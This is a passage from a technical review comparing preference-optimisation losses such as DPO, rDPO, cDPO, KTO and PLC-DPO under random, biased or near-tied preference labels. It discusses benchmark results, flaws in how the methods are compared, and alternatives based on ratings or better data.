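After one pass, though, cDPO and rDPO are within a point of DPO at every flip rate. Early in training all margins are close to zero, so each of these losses gives every pair the same weight. The losses then differ only by a constant factor, which the usual optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels. This stage lasts long here because β is 0.01, so a log-ratio gap of 100 nats gives a margin of only 1.

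PLC-DPO and RW-DPO beat DPO trained on clean labels at every flip rate, and the PLC-DPO result comes from a competing paper. It is less clear that they succeed by repairing labels. When 10%, 20% and 30% of labels were flipped, 10%, 20% and 30% of PLC-DPO's correction fell on the flipped pairs, as expected by chance. RW-DPO put 26%, 43% and 51% of its correction on flipped pairs but did no better overall than PLC-DPO. The paper *PLC-DPO* reports better detection by its method in another setting.

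After one pass on unflipped labels, both methods were also about 11 points ahead of DPO, close to DPO's result after two passes. Perhaps they work much like extra training, by pushing the model further in directions it has already taken. Comparing them with DPO trained for three or four passes would test this.

These noise tests did not include KTO. *PLC-DPO* ran it only on the original UltraFeedback labels, not the flipped ones, and Luo and colleagues did not run it. The main reasons to use KTO under random flips are that its loss is symmetric when the two weights are equal and that the sigmoid loss, which saturates in the same way, gave good results.

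### When errors depend on the text

Correcting for random label flips can restore the size of a learned preference, but not its direction if the flips depend on some other feature. In another simulation by Luo and colleagues, the chance of a flip rose with a feature unrelated to the true preference. At a 30% flip rate, the learned direction was off by 37 degrees for both DPO and rDPO and 36 degrees for RW-DPO, compared with 9 degrees for a fit on correct labels. At 40%, all three methods were off by more than 58 degrees.

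Language models show a similar problem. Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback data in which 30% or 50% of the labels favoured the longer response. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's on 150 prompts.

| Method | Win rate, 30% biased | Tokens per answer | Win rate, 50% biased | Tokens per answer |
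|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2 | 407 | 35.5 | 418 |
| IPO | 45.2 | 372 | 43.3 | 426 |
| rDPO | 57.0 | 450 | 58.3 | 472 |
| cDPO | 33.5 | 366 | 29.4 | 361 |

rDPO has the highest win rate and also the longest answers, so it learned the injected bias most thoroughly. Since automatic judges often favour length, part of its win rate may be the bias itself.

When the researchers instead flipped labels in favour of harmful responses, no standard method was reliably better. As the share of bad labels rose from 5% to 15%, the harmfulness score of rDPO's answers rose from 3.38 to 3.96, while cDPO's fell from 3.76 to 3.28. The drop for cDPO is probably noise, since more bad labels should not make a model safer. The researchers' own method, which first learns each bias from a small dataset that contains it, scored lower than the standard methods throughout. It has an advantage because it is given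 information about what went wrong, which a developer may not have.

The same problem arises when an attacker flips labels deliberately. Yang and colleagues point out that rDPO's correction suits random, symmetric flips, and an attacker's flips need not be random or symmetric.

Methods that look for wrong labels work poorly when the errors fall on hard pairs. If a model already ranks a pair the wrong way, flipping the label makes it agree with the model, so the error is hard to detect. *PLC-DPO* flipped hard pairs in 5% of the data, and their average flip score was 0.07, compared with 0.28 for unflipped pairs. The scores detected such flips no better than chance until 30% of the data was flipped, and only slightly better at that level.

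To test the effect of near-ties, *PLC-DPO* replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, and labelled one response in each at random as preferred. The method's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% with 30% of pairs replaced. The win rate of RE-PO, which has no category for ties, rose from 46.8% to 51.6%. The paper did not repeat this test without PLC-DPO's tie category. On ordinary data, removing that category lowered the average win rate by only 1.4 points, so the rest of the method may account for much of the gain.

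### When feedback is unpaired or uneven

KTO is the natural choice when people rate single responses, because DPO cannot use such data without first building pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends KTO for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from a live product, for classes as uneven as 90% to 10%, and for noisy labels. The first two recommendations fit an experiment by Ethayarajh and colleagues, in which KTO still beat DPO after they discarded 90% of the good responses. For noisy labels, though, KTO protects less well against flips when good and bad responses have unequal weights, unless those weights exactly balance the recorded classes.

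When the data do come in pairs, splitting them for KTO discards the information about which two responses were compared.

### When the responses come from the model itself

That loss of information may help explain KTO's weak results on responses written by the model under training. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, four models each wrote five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model chose the best and worst of each five as a pair. The table averages three scores, two from AlpacaEval 2 (with and without length correction) and one from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

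| Starting model | DPO | IPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 40.7 | 35.2 | 31.7 | 44.1 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 19.9 | 19.9 | 17.8 | 26.9 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 64.6 | 58.4 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 39.5 | 31.4 | 36.6 | 40.2 |

KTO scores 2 to 9 points below DPO on all four models. Liu and colleagues also found DPO slightly ahead in *Humanline*, where the model kept generating new responses during training.

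The researchers then trained Mistral with randomly flipped labels, testing only variants of SimPO. Label smoothing raised SimPO's average by 1.0 point at both 10% and 20% flips. Their own method, γ-PO, sets a higher target for pairs with a clear margin and a lower one for doubtful pairs. It scored higher than SimPO by 2.1 points without flips, 1.4 at 10% and 1.6 at 20%, so its advantage does not come from handling flips better.

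### Faults in the comparisons

Training settings can affect scores as much as wrong labels do. In the test by Luo and colleagues, a second pass over the data raised DPO's score on clean labels by 12 points, whereas flipping 20% of the labels lowered it by 8. A method can therefore look robust only because it trains faster. The choice of learning rate can also distort a comparison. *PLC-DPO* used the same rate for every method, including KTO, although Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a rate for KTO that is 2 to 10 times DPO's. A shared rate keeps the comparison simple but may test one method at its best setting and another far from it.

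**Random variation.** *PLC-DPO* also trained DPO with three random seeds and compared each model with the DPO model from the first seed. The average win rate should be close to 50%, but it was 46.9% on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts and 41.3% on Vicuna, which has only 80 prompts and where the standard deviation was 7.8 points. The paper's main table of results with flipped labels uses the same 80 prompts. In that table, PLC-DPO's win rate increases from 65.6% to 71.3% as the flip rate goes from 10% to 20%, a rise well within this variation.

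If a judge makes random errors in 20% of comparisons, a true win rate of 60% appears as 56%. Systematic errors are worse because they can change the winner, and testing on more prompts does not remove them. The results from Luo and colleagues and from *PLC-DPO* both rely mainly on the same Skywork reward model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used different judges.

A win rate against DPO trained on clean labels can't be compared with one against DPO trained on flipped labels. In the Nectar-60k results above, DPO gets worse as more labels are flipped, so another method's win rate against it can rise even while that method's own answers get worse.

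Some papers use the name rDPO for label smoothing or cite work on response length as its source. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses RDPO for a loss that includes ratings. The safest way to find out which loss a baseline used is to read its code.

Artificial label flips affect every pair with the same probability, while real labeling mistakes cluster on ambiguous prompts and on features such as length. A good result at 20% artificial flips therefore does not show which real datasets a method would help with.

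### A better loss or better data

Spending money on data can improve results more than changing the loss. In 2026 work on weak annotators, Afzali and colleagues trained a small model on 30% of the human labels and had it label the other 70% of the pairs. They weighted each of those pairs by the small model's confidence. The table compares the small model's weighted labels with human labels on the same 70%, averaged over three datasets. Each score is the percentage of answers that a reward model rated above the starting model's.

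| Strong model and loss | Human labels | Confidence-weighted labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, DPO | 58.4 | 60.3 |
| OPT-13B, IPO | 58.3 | 61.5 |
| OPT-13B, rDPO | 56.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DPO | 73.7 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, IPO | 74.6 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rDPO | 73.5 | 77.3 |

With human labels, the choice of loss changes the score by at most about 2 points. Changing the labels and weights adds 1.9 to 6.4 points, even though the small models agreed with only 63% to 69% of human labels in a separate test. Confidence weighting seems to help by concentrating training on clear cases.

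The comparison is imperfect because each score comes from one run and the starting models differ. The starting models differ because the researchers first fine-tuned each one on the responses marked as preferred in its own set of labels. Weaker starting models would make the gains from confidence weighting look larger.

Ratings tell a method how strong each preference is. The simplest loss of Viano and colleagues is

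loss = −log σ(margin − c × rating gap),

where the rating gap is the preferred response's rating minus the other's, and c reflects how far the developer trusts the ratings. A wide gap calls for a large margin, and a gap of zero gives ordinary DPO. Their second method, ML-RDPO, adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(margin) + (rating gap − margin)² / (2V).

A smaller V gives the ratings more influence. With V = 1 and a single label, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.23 when the rating gap is 1, and at 0.48 when the gap is 0.1. DPO alone would increase both margins without limit. If the ratings contradict the label, with a gap of −1, the loss is lowest at a margin of −0.40, so the ratings override the label. UltraFeedback's ratings cannot serve as a separate check on its labels, because the labels are derived from them.

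Viano and colleagues found that both methods beat DPO, IPO and SimPO on average across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also proved that with accurate ratings, the error bound no longer grows exponentially with the range of rewards, as the usual bounds do.

People can find it hard to give consistent scores, so Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask which of two preferences is stronger. Their loss subtracts the weaker preference's margin, treated as a fixed target, from the stronger one's and applies the logistic loss to the difference. On UltraFeedback with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, choosing the comparisons so that every preference was equally represented raised ranking accuracy about 8 points above the nearest baseline, while choosing them at random produced better text. Selecting a method for a chatbot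 by accuracy alone could therefore lead to the wrong choice. When a language model supplied the judgements of strength, only the generated text improved.

Chittepu and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 (2023) as an earlier example of basing reward-model margins on preference scores.

Another option is to make the difference between the responses in each pair clearer. *SeaPO* (2025) injects errors into responses to create worse alternatives. Training on these pairs raised DPO's average by almost 4 points over training on the original data, and KTO did even better. The errors are in the text and the labels remain correct, so this is little evidence of how KTO performs with flipped labels.

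The benefit of repeat labels is less clear. Suppose a developer can afford 30,000 labels and 20% are flipped at random. If the developer collects three labels for each of 10,000 pairs and takes the majority vote, about 10% of the votes will be wrong. Those votes are equivalent to about 6,300 clean comparisons, according to the (1 − 2ε)² factor in the error bound of Chowdhury and colleagues. One label for each of 30,000 different pairs is equivalent to 10,800, provided that the loss corrects for the right flip rate. Repeat labels make more sense for a small validation set, where they give a more accurate standard for choosing ε, the learning rate and the loss.
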